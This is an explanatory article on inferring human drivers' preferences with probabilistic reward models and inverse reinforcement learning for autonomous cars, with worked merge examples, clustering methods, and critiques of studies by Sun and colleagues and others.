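# Inferring human drivers' preferences in traffic with probabilistic reward models

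## What does it mean to describe a driver by a reward function, and why is one function not enough?

Probabilistic reward models are a family of methods for predicting what a human driver will do next, used mainly in autonomous cars that share the road with people. They describe each driver by a reward function, a formula that scores a stretch of driving by how well it serves what the driver wants. Because drivers want different things, the methods learn a distribution of reward functions from recorded traffic, then estimate which one fits the particular driver nearby. The name comes from *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

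In a typical merge, an autonomous car (the ego car) is on a ramp that will soon end, and a human driver on the main road is approaching the gap it needs. That driver may brake to let it in, hold speed, or accelerate and close the gap. Lin and Tian (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that the length of the ramp leaves little time to decide and that the other driver's willingness to yield is only partly observable. If the ego car wrongly expects the driver to yield, it pulls out in front of someone who is speeding up, but if it assumes that nobody will yield, it may come to a stop at the end of the ramp.

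### Scoring a manoeuvre

A reward function starts from features, the measurable quantities that a driver might care about. For motorway driving, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), the time gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, and the braking that a manoeuvre forces on other people. Each feature has a reward weight, a number for how much it matters to the driver. It is often easier to count what a driver dislikes, in which case the formula is a cost function, the negative of a reward. With ξ for a trajectory (the path and speed of the car over some seconds), f(ξ) for its list of feature values and θ for the list of weights, the cost is

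C(ξ, θ) = θᵀf(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + …

The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this linear form and gave driving as an example of a task where people can show the right trade-off more easily than they can write it down.

Researchers can't observe a driver's weights directly, so they estimate them from behaviour. Ng and Russell posed that problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and searches for good behaviour.

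### From scores to probabilities

The abstract of that first paper speaks of optimal behaviour. Real drivers hesitate, misjudge gaps and look at the radio, and a model that allows only perfect choices would have to treat every lapse as impossible. The usual remedy is the noisily rational driver, who mostly picks low-cost trajectories but can pick any:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(−β C(ξ, θ)) / Σ exp(−β C(ξ′, θ))

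The denominator sums over every trajectory ξ′ the driver could have chosen, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the driver favours trajectories with higher reward. When the observed trajectory is held fixed and θ varies, the same expression is the likelihood that IRL maximises.

A simple version of the merge has only two features, delay and closeness to the other car. Braking has feature values (2, 0), since it causes much delay and no closeness. Holding speed has (1, 1) and accelerating has (0, 2). A considerate driver might have weights (0.5, 1.5), so that closeness matters three times as much as delay. The rewards for braking, holding and accelerating are the negative weighted sums, −1, −2 and −3. With β = 1, their exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and dividing each by their sum, 0.553, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.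 A hurried driver with the weights swapped, (1.5, 0.5), has the same probabilities in reverse order and so accelerates about two times in three.

At β = 0 both drivers would choose each of the three actions a third of the time. At β = 3 the considerate driver would brake 95% of the time. A car that sets β too high infers too much from a single action. One observed acceleration favours the hurried driver over the considerate one by about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 400 to 1 at β = 3, so the car can mistake a single lapse for a character trait. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β along with the reward avoids this.

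The exponential rule can be derived in at least three ways. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average features in the data, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the one with the greatest entropy because it adds no further preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula by assuming that a person settles for an option that is good enough. The smaller the shortfall from the best option that this person tolerates, the larger the β. The third derivation comes from economics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which people always take the option that is best for them, but the analyst can't see everything that makes it best. If the hidden part follows an extreme value distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is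 again the exponential rule, which economists call multinomial logit. On that reading, the noise may have little to do with carelessness, since the driver who closes the gap may have seen a lorry in the mirror that the ego car's sensors missed.

The fact that three derivations lead to the exponential rule is not evidence that people follow it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the rule is useful in practice but calls for richer models of limited rationality, and *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) calls the mismatch with real human behaviour a bottleneck for robots that work with people. One weakness is that the rule counts near-copies as separate options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick a route across a grid. With one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more routes on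 the right, nearly identical to the one already there. The rule predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, but 41% went left. The second group had only about 37 people, but the gap between prediction and result is wide.

Adding a second way of braking with the same delay and closeness has the same effect at the merge. It raises the considerate driver's probability of braking from 0.665 to 0.799, although the driver has not changed. Real trajectories vary continuously, so the denominator becomes an integral over infinitely many of them, which Huang and colleagues approximate with about 30 sampled candidates that combine a target speed with a target lane. Because the probabilities depend on which candidates are included, the choice of candidates is in effect part of the driver model.

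### Rewards and policies

A reward model is a model of why a driver acts. The alternative is a policy, which maps each situation directly to probabilities of actions. Imitation learning fits a policy to recorded situation-action pairs without assuming that the driver has a goal. At this one merge, the considerate driver's policy is the row 0.665, 0.245, 0.090, and the data could not favour either kind of model over the other.

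A reward function, unlike a policy fitted only to the old merge, can still predict what a driver will do when the situation changes. Suppose the gap is larger, so that letting the ego car in delays the driver by one unit instead of two. The features of braking are now (1, 0). With both drivers' weights unchanged, the formula predicts that the considerate driver brakes with probability 0.77 and the hurried driver with probability 0.31, up from 0.09. Ng and Russell had this kind of transfer in mind when they called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

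The advantage shrinks where recordings are plentiful. Rawat and Rust note that models without preferences can also predict the effect of a change if the past contains enough variation of the right kind. For example, a policy trained on thousands of merges with gaps of every size would handle another merge well. Rewards are most useful in situations without a close precedent, which an autonomous car may well create if it merges unlike any human in the data.

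Transfer also depends on having found the right weights, and behaviour may not identify them uniquely. In the original merge, delay and closeness add up to 2 for every action, so raising both weights by the same amount raises every cost equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weights of (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) therefore describe the same considerate driver there. With the larger gap, however, the first pair predicts braking with probability 0.77 and the second with 0.90. Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of exact weights an ill-posed problem for this sort of reason, and Rawat and Rust count it among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share. A milder ambiguity arises because only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so choices alone cannot distinguish a driver with strong preferences from a more consistent driver with weaker preferences.

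### One reward for two drivers

Early applications fitted one reward function to all drivers. Ziebart and colleagues learned a single "collective utility function" from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. This is a reasonable way to estimate how taxi drivers in general view left turns, but the same procedure goes wrong at a merge.

In a set of unlabeled recordings where half the drivers are considerate and half are hurried, people brake 37.8% of the time, hold speed 24.5% and accelerate 37.8%. Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts θ until the average features under the model equal those in the data. The average delay here is 2 × 0.378 + 1 × 0.245, or 1.00 after rounding, and the average closeness is the same. Equal weights, θ = (1, 1), match both averages because the weighted sum of delay and closeness is then 2 for every action, so each action has probability one third and both averages equal 1.

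| Action | Considerate driver | Hurried driver | Equal mix of the two | Single fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.378 | 0.333 |
| Hold speed | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| Accelerate | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

A single fitted reward function merges two drivers with clear and opposite preferences into one who is indistinguishable from a driver picking at random. More data would not help, because for any choice of θ and β in this example, the probability of holding speed is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the other two actions. Holding can therefore never be the least likely action, even though it is the least likely in the mix of the two drivers. The chance of acceleration matters when an ego car is about to pull out. The fitted value of one third is nearly four times the true value for the considerate driver and half the true value for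 the hurried one.

A single reward function can reproduce the mix exactly if it gains another feature, such as a penalty for indecision that applies only to holding speed, but it still describes neither driver. More seriously, it gives the same forecast for a driver who has just dropped back as for one who has just surged forward, as long as their current options have the same features. A distribution over θ can distinguish the two drivers because the car can update it using Bayes' rule. The car multiplies its prior probability for each candidate set of weights by the likelihood of the driver's action under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the driver brakes, the car's belief shifts towards considerate weights. Repeating this update with each new observation is called online inference.

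*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that recorded behaviour usually comes from a mixed population. Huang and colleagues measured how much differences between drivers affect predictions, using 100 vehicles from a recording of US Highway 101. They fitted a separate reward to each vehicle and one shared reward to a sample of 20 vehicles, then compared predictions five seconds ahead, scoring each model by the best of its three most probable trajectories. The average error in the end position was 2.07 metres with the personal rewards and 2.68 metres with the shared reward.

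That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of personal rewards. Each vehicle was on camera for 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut this recording into 50 five-second pieces, which must overlap. They then assigned the pieces at random to training and testing, so some of the advantage may come from seconds that appear in both sets. With only about a minute of driving on one road, we also can't tell whether a driver is usually in a hurry or just was that morning.

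### Three kinds of variety

Suppose the driver on the main road accelerates. The driver may usually be in a hurry, or may be a considerate person who is late today or has just lost patience after letting three cars in. Or the driver may be as considerate as always, and this was the one time in eleven when such a driver accelerates anyway. The first explanation involves differences between drivers, the second changes in one driver over time, and the third random variation around a fixed preference. These explanations cannot be distinguished from a single manoeuvre, but they lead to different predictions about the next few seconds.

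Separating differences between drivers from variation within each driver takes repeated measurements of the same people under the same conditions. In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 11 drivers followed an autonomous lead car through the same programme of speeds, up to 12 times each. Differences between drivers made up 75.3% of the residual variance, and differences between one driver's own runs made up the other 24.7%. This is good evidence for giving each driver separate weights, although it comes from one site and one pair of vehicles, and covers car-following but not merging. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that fluctuations in car-following came mainly from inconsistency within drivers. The two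 findings need not conflict, because a driver who always stays ten metres further back than others adds a lot to the variance between drivers but nothing to the fluctuations.

Drivers also differ in how consistent they are. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) compares how much each driver's style varies when everyone drives the same vehicle, and finds that most mild drivers vary little while some others vary a lot. A driver's behaviour can also change within a drive. In *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025) give an example similar to the merge, in which a driver who comes up behind a slower vehicle may ease off, keep going for a moment, or accelerate to change lanes. They use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that gives a following car's acceleration from its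 speed, its distance from the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Fitted with one set of parameters, the formula tends to average these distinct responses, much as the single reward did with two drivers. They therefore let one driver switch between several parameter sets. Many reward models instead hold the weights fixed for a whole recorded trajectory, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work.

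The noisily rational model of a driver allows for random variation, but it is too simple if the car treats the variation at each moment as independent. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Context Is Not Enough* that the variation left unexplained by speed, gap and relative speed has a structure in time, because it comes from things like unseen intentions, errors of perception and memory. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the acceleration predicted by a standard model from the actual acceleration and compared the remainder with itself five seconds later. The correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.22 for a model with independent noise at each instant. A driver who is a little slow to accelerate tends to stay slow for several seconds, and a car that samples ten times a second can mistake five seconds of this for fifty independent signs that the driver is considerate.

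## How can a whole range of driver rewards be learned from unlabelled driving data?

Traffic recordings contain positions and speeds but not what any driver wanted. Learning a range of rewards from them is circular, because grouping drivers by what they want requires an estimate of each driver's reward, and a few seconds of driving give a poor estimate unless the researcher can pool data from drivers who want the same things.

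### Clustering drivers by reward

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, broke the circle with expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that starts from random guesses and alternates two steps until they settle. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, K, and gives each cluster j random weights θⱼ and a share ρⱼ of the trajectories. The expectation step computes the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j:

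zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ P(ξᵢ | θⱼ) / Σₗ ρₗ P(ξᵢ | θₗ)

The maximisation step then runs IRL once for each cluster j, weighting trajectory i by zᵢⱼ, and resets ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all trajectories.

If the current guess in the merge example is that half the drivers are considerate and half are hurried, a driver who brakes belongs to the considerate cluster with probability 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090) = 0.88. A driver who holds speed counts half towards each cluster. But one action per driver is not enough to learn the clusters. The three action frequencies add up to one, so they provide only two independent numbers, while the model has three unknowns: the balance between delay and closeness in each of the two clusters, and the split between the clusters. Longer trajectories help because they include several choices by the same driver.

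In a simple highway simulator, one person acted out four driving styles, including one that avoided the verge but hit every car. Clustering the recordings by reward worked better than fitting one reward to all of them. In a small grid world with two kinds of traveller, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set the number of clusters to five and got two distinct policies plus three copies, so using too many clusters did little harm there.

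*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes the need to choose K by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of clusters. The prior probability that a trajectory joins an existing cluster is proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, and the probability that it starts a new cluster is proportional to α. With α = 1 and nine trajectories already placed, a tenth has a one-in-ten prior chance of starting its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly proposes new assignments and rewards, and accepts or rejects them according to how well they explain the data. It therefore produces many plausible groupings, whereas EM produces one.

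The choice of method made a large difference on a simulated three-lane highway with three artificial drivers. Choi and Kim measured how much of a driver's true reward would be lost by driving according to the estimated reward. The average loss was 0.35 with the Dirichlet process and 0.52 when they fitted every trajectory separately. With EM, it was 0.89 with K set to six and 4.53 with K set to three, the correct number, so clustering can be worse than not clustering at all. With K set to three, EM found only 2.2 clusters on average because it had settled on a poor grouping that no small adjustment could improve. *LiMIIRL* (2021) reduces this risk by starting the procedure from a better first guess, and found distinct driving styles in a large set of real GPS trajectories.

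The EM and Dirichlet methods are hard to apply to real traffic because both assume a finite list of states. To score one trial set of weights, they must work out how good each action is in every state, including states no driver ever visited. If each car has 20 possible positions and 20 possible speeds, two cars give 160,000 states and three give 64 million. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) reported that maximum-entropy IRL on a grid could handle a simulated robot arm with two links, which has four state dimensions, but became intractable with more links. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) alternated between clustering and reward learning on continuous trajectories, but these came from simulated robot cars. As late as October 2026, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*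 described most methods for multiple intentions as limited to discrete states.

### Sorting trajectories by their features

Sun and colleagues avoid this circularity by sorting the trajectories before estimating any rewards, using the same features that will later enter the reward. For cars in roundabouts they use three features, each averaged over the whole trajectory: the squared difference between actual and desired speed, the squared acceleration, and the squared jerk. They leave out steering because they consider only movement along a fixed path. Each trajectory is then represented as a point in a three-dimensional space.

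The desired speed depends on the bend. The printed formula is √(1.8κ), where κ is the curvature of the path. Since curvature is one divided by the radius, this gives higher speeds for tighter bends. For a bend of radius 20 m it yields 0.3, which is not in units of speed. If κ is the radius, the formula becomes the usual rule for limiting sideways acceleration to 1.8 m/s², and the desired speed on the same bend is 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. The error is presumably in the notation and not in the experiment, but anyone who reimplements the method from the text needs to correct it.

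Sun and colleagues then learn reward weights in one of two ways. They can fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and learn one set of weights from the trajectories in each cluster. EM is used here too, but it only fits bell curves to points, with no IRL inside the loop. Or they can learn a separate set of weights for every recorded trajectory, to be searched later for the nearest neighbours of a new driver.

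Sun and colleagues define the mixture as a distribution over θ, but their algorithm fits it to the features. The result is a short list of weight vectors, three in the roundabout experiment. All drivers in a cluster share the same weights, even if they are far apart within it. The neighbour version comes closer to a whole range of rewards because it can use a different weight vector for each of the 210 training trajectories.

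### Estimating weights from the shape of a peak

Both versions need a way to learn weights from continuous driving. The difficulty lies in the denominator of the noisily rational formula, an integral over everything the driver could have done. Levine and Koltun replace it with one that has a known answer. They consider only small changes to the recorded trajectory and approximate the total reward nearby with a quadratic function, which needs only the slope and the curvature at that point. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, and the area under a Gaussian has a simple formula. Statisticians know this as the Laplace approximation. Let u be the list of the driver's actions and d its length, g the gradient of the total reward with respect to those actions, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Then

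log P(u | θ) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

If the recorded trajectory is exactly at a peak of the reward, g is zero. Away from the peak, the first term is negative and acts as a penalty. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. The best weights therefore put the driver's actual trajectory on or near a sharp peak, so that any small change to it would clearly lower the reward.

Suppose a driver is 2 m/s below the desired speed and chooses a single acceleration u for one second. The cost is θ₁(2 − u)² + θ₂u², where 2 − u is the speed shortfall that remains after that second. The driver chooses 0.5 m/s². With weights (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 3), this is the best choice and the gradient is zero. With weights (3, 1), the best choice would have been 1.5 m/s², and the formula makes the observed 0.5 m/s² about 55 times less likely than under (1, 3). The approximation is exact here because the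 cost is quadratic.

One action fixes the ratio of the weights but not their size. Multiplying both by ten makes the peak sharper and raises the likelihood, which keeps rising as the weights grow. If the driver faces the same choice twice and picks 0.4 and then 0.6, the best weights are 12.5 and 37.5. The ratio is still one to three, but the scatter between the two choices now determines their size. Large weights therefore indicate a consistent driver, so their size replaces β as the measure of consistency.

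The method does not need to divide the state space into a grid, and if the vehicle's dynamics are linearised, computing time grows linearly with the trajectory's length. Levine and Koltun tested it in a continuous driving simulator on sixteen 13-second examples of human driving in three styles. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the human in new examples. The learned tailgater matched the human less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 km/h. Levine and Koltun already knew which style each example showed, so the experiment tested whether the method could learn reward weights but not whether it could sort examples by style.

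However, the approximation covers only actions close to what the driver did. At a merge, braking to stay behind and accelerating to get ahead may each have a higher reward than the actions in between. If the driver braked, the formula measures how good that braking was compared with slightly harder or softer braking, but not how attractive accelerating was. Levine and Koltun see this as an advantage, because the method can learn from a skilled driver who takes every bend perfectly on a badly chosen route. They also concede that it wastes information when people do consider all their options. Huang and colleagues doubt that real drivers' behaviour is even locally optimal, and sample whole alternative manoeuvres instead.

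The features must also vary smoothly, which rules out features such as a collision indicator that jumps from zero to one. Neither limit should matter much for the roundabout features, because squared deviations in speed, acceleration and jerk along a fixed path form roughly a single bowl, with one lowest point.

### From recent motion to a forecast

Once the weights are stored, the ego car can look up a driver it has never seen. It computes the three features over the last few steps of that driver's motion. In the mixture version it finds the most probable cluster and takes that cluster's weights. In the neighbour version it finds the k stored trajectories with the most similar features and combines their weights, giving closer ones more influence:

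θ̂ = Σ θ(s) / d(s, q)

Here q is the new driver's point in feature space, s runs over the neighbours, and d is the distance between the two points. Sun and colleagues then forecast the driver's motion with model predictive control (MPC), a planning method that computes a short trajectory, carries out its first step and plans again. They plan from that driver's position, computing the trajectory with the lowest cost under the estimated weights. They repeat the lookup and the planning at the next time step, so the estimated weights can change if the driver's behaviour changes halfway round.

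The printed formula omits a step needed for a weighted average, dividing by the sum of the 1/d terms. For neighbours at distances 0.5 and 2, the factors are 2 and 0.5, so the result is 2.5 times too large. This doesn't affect the forecasts, because multiplying every cost by 2.5 doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest cost. It would change the probabilities, though, raising the considerate driver's probability of braking at the merge from 0.665 to 0.92 with β = 1. The error also grows as the neighbours get closer, so the car's predictions would be most overconfident for drivers who resemble the recorded ones. Anyone who wants to use these weights in Bayes' rule has to normalise them first.

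Even with normalised factors, a neighbour who drove very smoothly may dominate the average. The size of a weight vector reflects how consistent the driver was, so that neighbour's weights may be ten times as large as the others. Rescaling all stored weights to a common size would prevent this, but would discard their information about consistency.

### Results on artificial and real drivers

Sun and colleagues first tested the method on artificial drivers whose preferences they knew. Each driver was a point that moved towards a target state, and the ratio of two cost weights expressed the importance of reaching the target relative to saving effort. They drew the ratio from two groups, one centred on 4 and the other on 0.4. They trained the method on 1,800 trajectories and tested it on 200, measuring the average distance between the predicted and true trajectories.

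The real driving data came from INTERACTION, a public dataset of recorded traffic. Sun and colleagues chose 270 trajectories from two roundabouts, one German and one American, and used 210 for training and 60 for testing.

| Average error (m) | Single reward | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial drivers | 0.056 | 0.0098 (2 clusters) | 0.0032 (1 neighbour) |
| Real roundabouts | 9.91 | 8.67 (3 clusters) | 6.46 (19 neighbours) |

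On the artificial data, the mixture cut the error by 82% and the neighbours cut it by 94%. These conditions were highly favourable, because the drivers optimised exactly the kind of cost that the method assumes and the mixture had the correct number of clusters. On real drivers, the reductions were 13% and 35% respectively. The 13% reduction is a difference of 1.24 m over 60 test trajectories, reported without a significance test, and could be partly luck. The 35% reduction is more convincing, although Sun and colleagues report the result for 19 neighbours because it was the best, and they describe no separate validation data for that choice. Even with this reduction, the average error was 6.46 m, which is more than the length of a car.

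As the number of neighbours, k, increased, errors rose steadily on the artificial data but fell on the real data. The 1,800 artificial trajectories contain no noise and densely cover a single dimension of preference, so the nearest neighbour has almost exactly the right weights. Each additional neighbour is a little less similar and makes the estimate worse. With only 210 real trajectories in three dimensions, the nearest neighbour may be quite far away, and its weights come from one short recording with measurement errors. Averaging 19 independent estimates reduces their random error to 23% of its original size. But if k grew to include all 210 trajectories, the estimate would hardly depend on the driver, and the method would be close to learning a single reward. The best k balances random error against the error from including less similar drivers, and would probably be different for a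 larger or cleaner dataset.

Sun and colleagues also ran two user studies with the same ten students, all with a technical background in autonomous driving. In one, each student watched 60 videos and chose whether the driver preferred to track the desired speed, preferred to minimise acceleration, or had no preference. The answers matched the learned clusters well. But the videos showed simulated driving generated from the learned rewards, so the students could confirm that a reward with a heavy weight on acceleration produces gentle driving, but not that the real drivers wanted to drive that way. The answer options were also phrased in terms of the model's own features, so students could not report other impressions, such as that a driver looked lost.

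The other study addresses the question more directly. Students saw a real trajectory next to two simulated ones and picked the simulated one that mimicked it better. They favoured the mixture and the neighbours over the single reward, which agrees with the measured errors. However, there were only ten students, all from one field, and they may judge driving differently from someone waiting to enter the roundabout.

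### Drivers with the road to themselves

The clusters in the 2020 paper describe how people trade speed against comfort on an open road. Sun and colleagues deliberately picked drivers who got through the roundabout without much interaction, and none of the three features involves another car. The paper's introduction illustrates diverse preferences with a highway merge, where a conservative driver yields and an aggressive one goes first, but the experiment doesn't cover such interactions.

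That choice makes the data cleaner, because the features cannot distinguish braking for a bend from braking for a cyclist. But it also makes the roundabout result weak evidence about willingness to yield, since a person who takes bends briskly may well be happy to let others in. To cover merging, the reward would need a feature such as closeness, and the training data would need drivers whose choices depend on each other. That would make IRL considerably harder.

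### Similar driving, different rewards

The procedure depends on the assumption that drivers with similar features have similar rewards. Sun and colleagues base this assumption on the link between features and weights in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. They also use it to criticise earlier work that clustered people on one set of features and learned rewards from another, so members of a cluster might not share a reward. Using the same features for both steps helps but isn't enough, because features depend on the situation as well as the driver.

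The example with a single acceleration shows how the lookup can fail. A driver with weights (1, 3) who is 2 m/s too slow accelerates at 0.5 m/s², which gives features (squared shortfall and squared acceleration) of (2.25, 0.25). When only 1 m/s too slow, the same driver accelerates at 0.25 m/s² and has features (0.56, 0.06). Another driver, with weights (1, 1), who is also 1 m/s too slow accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and has features (0.25, 0.25). The first driver's two sets of features are 1.70 apart, but the second set is only 0.36 from the other driver's, so the lookup would pick the wrong driver's weights.

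The assumption would hold in this example if everyone started from the same situation, because the features would then vary only with the weights. Drivers who pass through the same roundabout with nobody in their way come reasonably close to that, which is another reason the chosen data suit the method. The assumption is less safe when the stored features are averages over the whole roundabout and the new driver's features cover only the last few steps. A gentle driver who has just braked at the entrance will briefly resemble people who always brake hard. The distances also depend on the features' units, so unless someone rescales the features, the one with the largest numbers determines which drivers count as neighbours.

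The lookup also returns a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty, and no choice of features would fix this. In the mixture version, a driver with a 51% probability of belonging to a cluster gets the same treatment as one with a 99% probability. The neighbour version can be worse because it averages the neighbours' weights. If the two nearest neighbours at the merge are a considerate driver and a hurried one at equal distances, the normalised average of their weights, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), is (1, 1). These weights describe the single average driver that the method was designed to replace, and they give MPC no reason to prefer any of the three actions.

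The older methods were better in this respect. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to a new trajectory to get a probability for each cluster's reward. Choi and Kim do the same but also leave some probability for a reward that nobody in the data had. Both then average the rewards, which suits an apprentice that is unsure what its teacher wants, because it does best by maximising the expected reward. A forecast of another driver should instead average the probability of each action under the different rewards. If the driver is equally likely to be considerate or hurried, braking and accelerating are then the two most likely actions, and the ego car should prepare for both. *SocialTraj* (2025) keeps a full posterior distribution over a single reward parameter, an angle that expresses how a driver weighs other people's interests against their own, and updates it as new motion data arrives.

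A single error figure per method cannot reveal this weakness. A method can achieve a low average distance between predicted and true trajectories by making a good best guess, but the car is supposed to use a distribution of rewards to estimate how likely the alternatives are.

### One reward for each driver

Huang and colleagues avoid similarity by fitting a separate reward to each driver. Their errors were 2.07 m with personal rewards and 2.68 m with a shared one, but the evaluation replayed the recording, so the car knew how the surrounding traffic would move. When Huang and colleagues replaced the replay with forecasts from standard traffic models, the error rose to 2.32 m with personal rewards and only to 2.72 m with the shared one, which reduced the advantage of personal rewards by about a third. Personal weights often heavily emphasise the risk from nearby vehicles, so they lose more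 accuracy when the forecast for those vehicles is wrong.

Personal rewards also need more data than a car can collect on a passing driver. Each was learned from 35 five-second segments of one person's driving and took about 18 minutes to compute on a desktop processor. At that rate, the nearly 3,000 vehicles in the dataset would take around 900 hours. That is acceptable for work done in advance, and parallel sampling would speed it up. But the ego car at the end of its ramp has perhaps three seconds of data on a stranger. Huang and colleagues see their method as mainly useful for cars that drive like their owners, and suggest that a car could infer other drivers' rewards from a stored distribution. The lookup of Sun and colleagues is an attempt at that inference.

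*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) continues the personal approach with Person2Drive, a benchmark in which each driver's identity is known. A reward model predicts a description of each person's style, and these descriptions vary within and between people much as their real styles do. A method that captures preferences should recognise the same person on another day, which can be tested directly with this kind of data but not with anonymous roundabout traffic.

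### Clustering drivers before learning their rewards

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 follow Sun and colleagues in sorting the driving data first and applying IRL afterwards. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this to fill a simulator with varied traffic for testing autonomous cars. For each vehicle in a set of drone recordings from a motorway, it calculates the share of time spent at low, medium and high risk, judged by the headway to the car in front and the time to a collision at current speeds. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the vehicles into cautious, normal and aggressive groups. Maximum-entropy IRL learns a reward for each group, and reinforcement learning turns each reward into a policy that can drive in the simulator.

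| Group | Vehicles | Weight on speed | Weight on headway | Weight on jerk | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2,297 | −2.86 | 0.17 | −2.82 | 85.08% | 3.22% |
| Normal | 7,776 | −1.36 | −0.52 | −3.28 | 90.96% | 6.91% |
| Aggressive | 7 | −4.41 | −1.30 | 6.19 | 76.64% | 13.61% |

The numbers are reward weights, so a positive one means that drivers in the group appear to like the feature. The headway weights make sense, with cautious drivers favouring a longer gap and aggressive drivers a shorter one. But the speed weights don't make sense, because they imply that all three groups dislike speed and that aggressive drivers dislike it most. All three groups also have a positive weight on sideways acceleration. Part of the explanation must be that the aggressive group contains only seven of the 10,080 vehicles, far too few to support ten separate weights. Correlated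 features can also trade off against each other, so that the reward as a whole predicts well while the individual weights mean little. It would therefore be a mistake to read the table as a psychological profile of aggressive drivers.

The driving results do not show that the grouping helped either, because Wang and colleagues compare their policies with imitation learning and other kinds of reinforcement learning, but not with a policy trained on one reward for all vehicles. Most of the improvement came from training all vehicles in the scene together. With the same rewards, the normal policy reached its goal 90.96% of the time when trained this way, compared with 63.80% when it trained alone among recorded traffic. The simulated traffic closely matched real headways and distances, but its most common speed was about 40 m/s, compared with 35 m/s in the recordings.

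The objection that Sun and colleagues raised in 2020 also applies to HAD-Gen. HAD-Gen uses time to collision in the clustering but not in the reward, and both of its risk measures depend on traffic density. A patient driver in a crowded lane spends a lot of time at short headways and could end up in the wrong group.

Drivers can instead be grouped by a known label, such as country. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) separate a general model of driving from a set of weights meant to represent local driving culture. They learn both from German motorway data, then keep the general model and refit only the weights for another country. In the best case, China, this takes 1.33% of the local data, which suggests that a range of rewards learned in one place could be adapted to another with little local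 data. It is less clear whether the refitted weights represent culture. Speeds are mostly between 15 and 45 m/s in the German data, but between 0 and 25 m/s for the models adapted to China and the United States, so the weights may partly reflect how congested the roads were.

The newest papers differ on whether to group trajectories before learning rewards. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) group them first. A neural network learns to place similar trajectories close together, a clustering step finds the groups without being given their number, and IRL then runs on each group. They argue that when grouping and reward learning happen together, it is hard to tell which one caused a bad result. Their method grouped trajectories and recovered rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, which does both at once.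 It removes the need for hand-chosen features, but it can still group people who moved alike for different reasons. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* returns to alternating between clustering and reward learning, and adds constraints that everyone shares. For drivers, that would mean learning once that nobody leaves the road, and using personal weights only where people differ.

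All but one of these methods give each trajectory a single reward from start to finish. The exception, the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), lets a driver switch between K rewards at any step, and a learned function of the current observations gives the probability of each. EM estimates the rewards and the switches together. Sun and colleagues allow for changes only during the lookup, which they repeat with the latest few steps. Their stored weights still come from whole trajectories, so a driver who entered the roundabout cautiously and left it in a hurry contributes one set of weights that fits neither half.

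## How does a car update its estimate of one driver within a few seconds?

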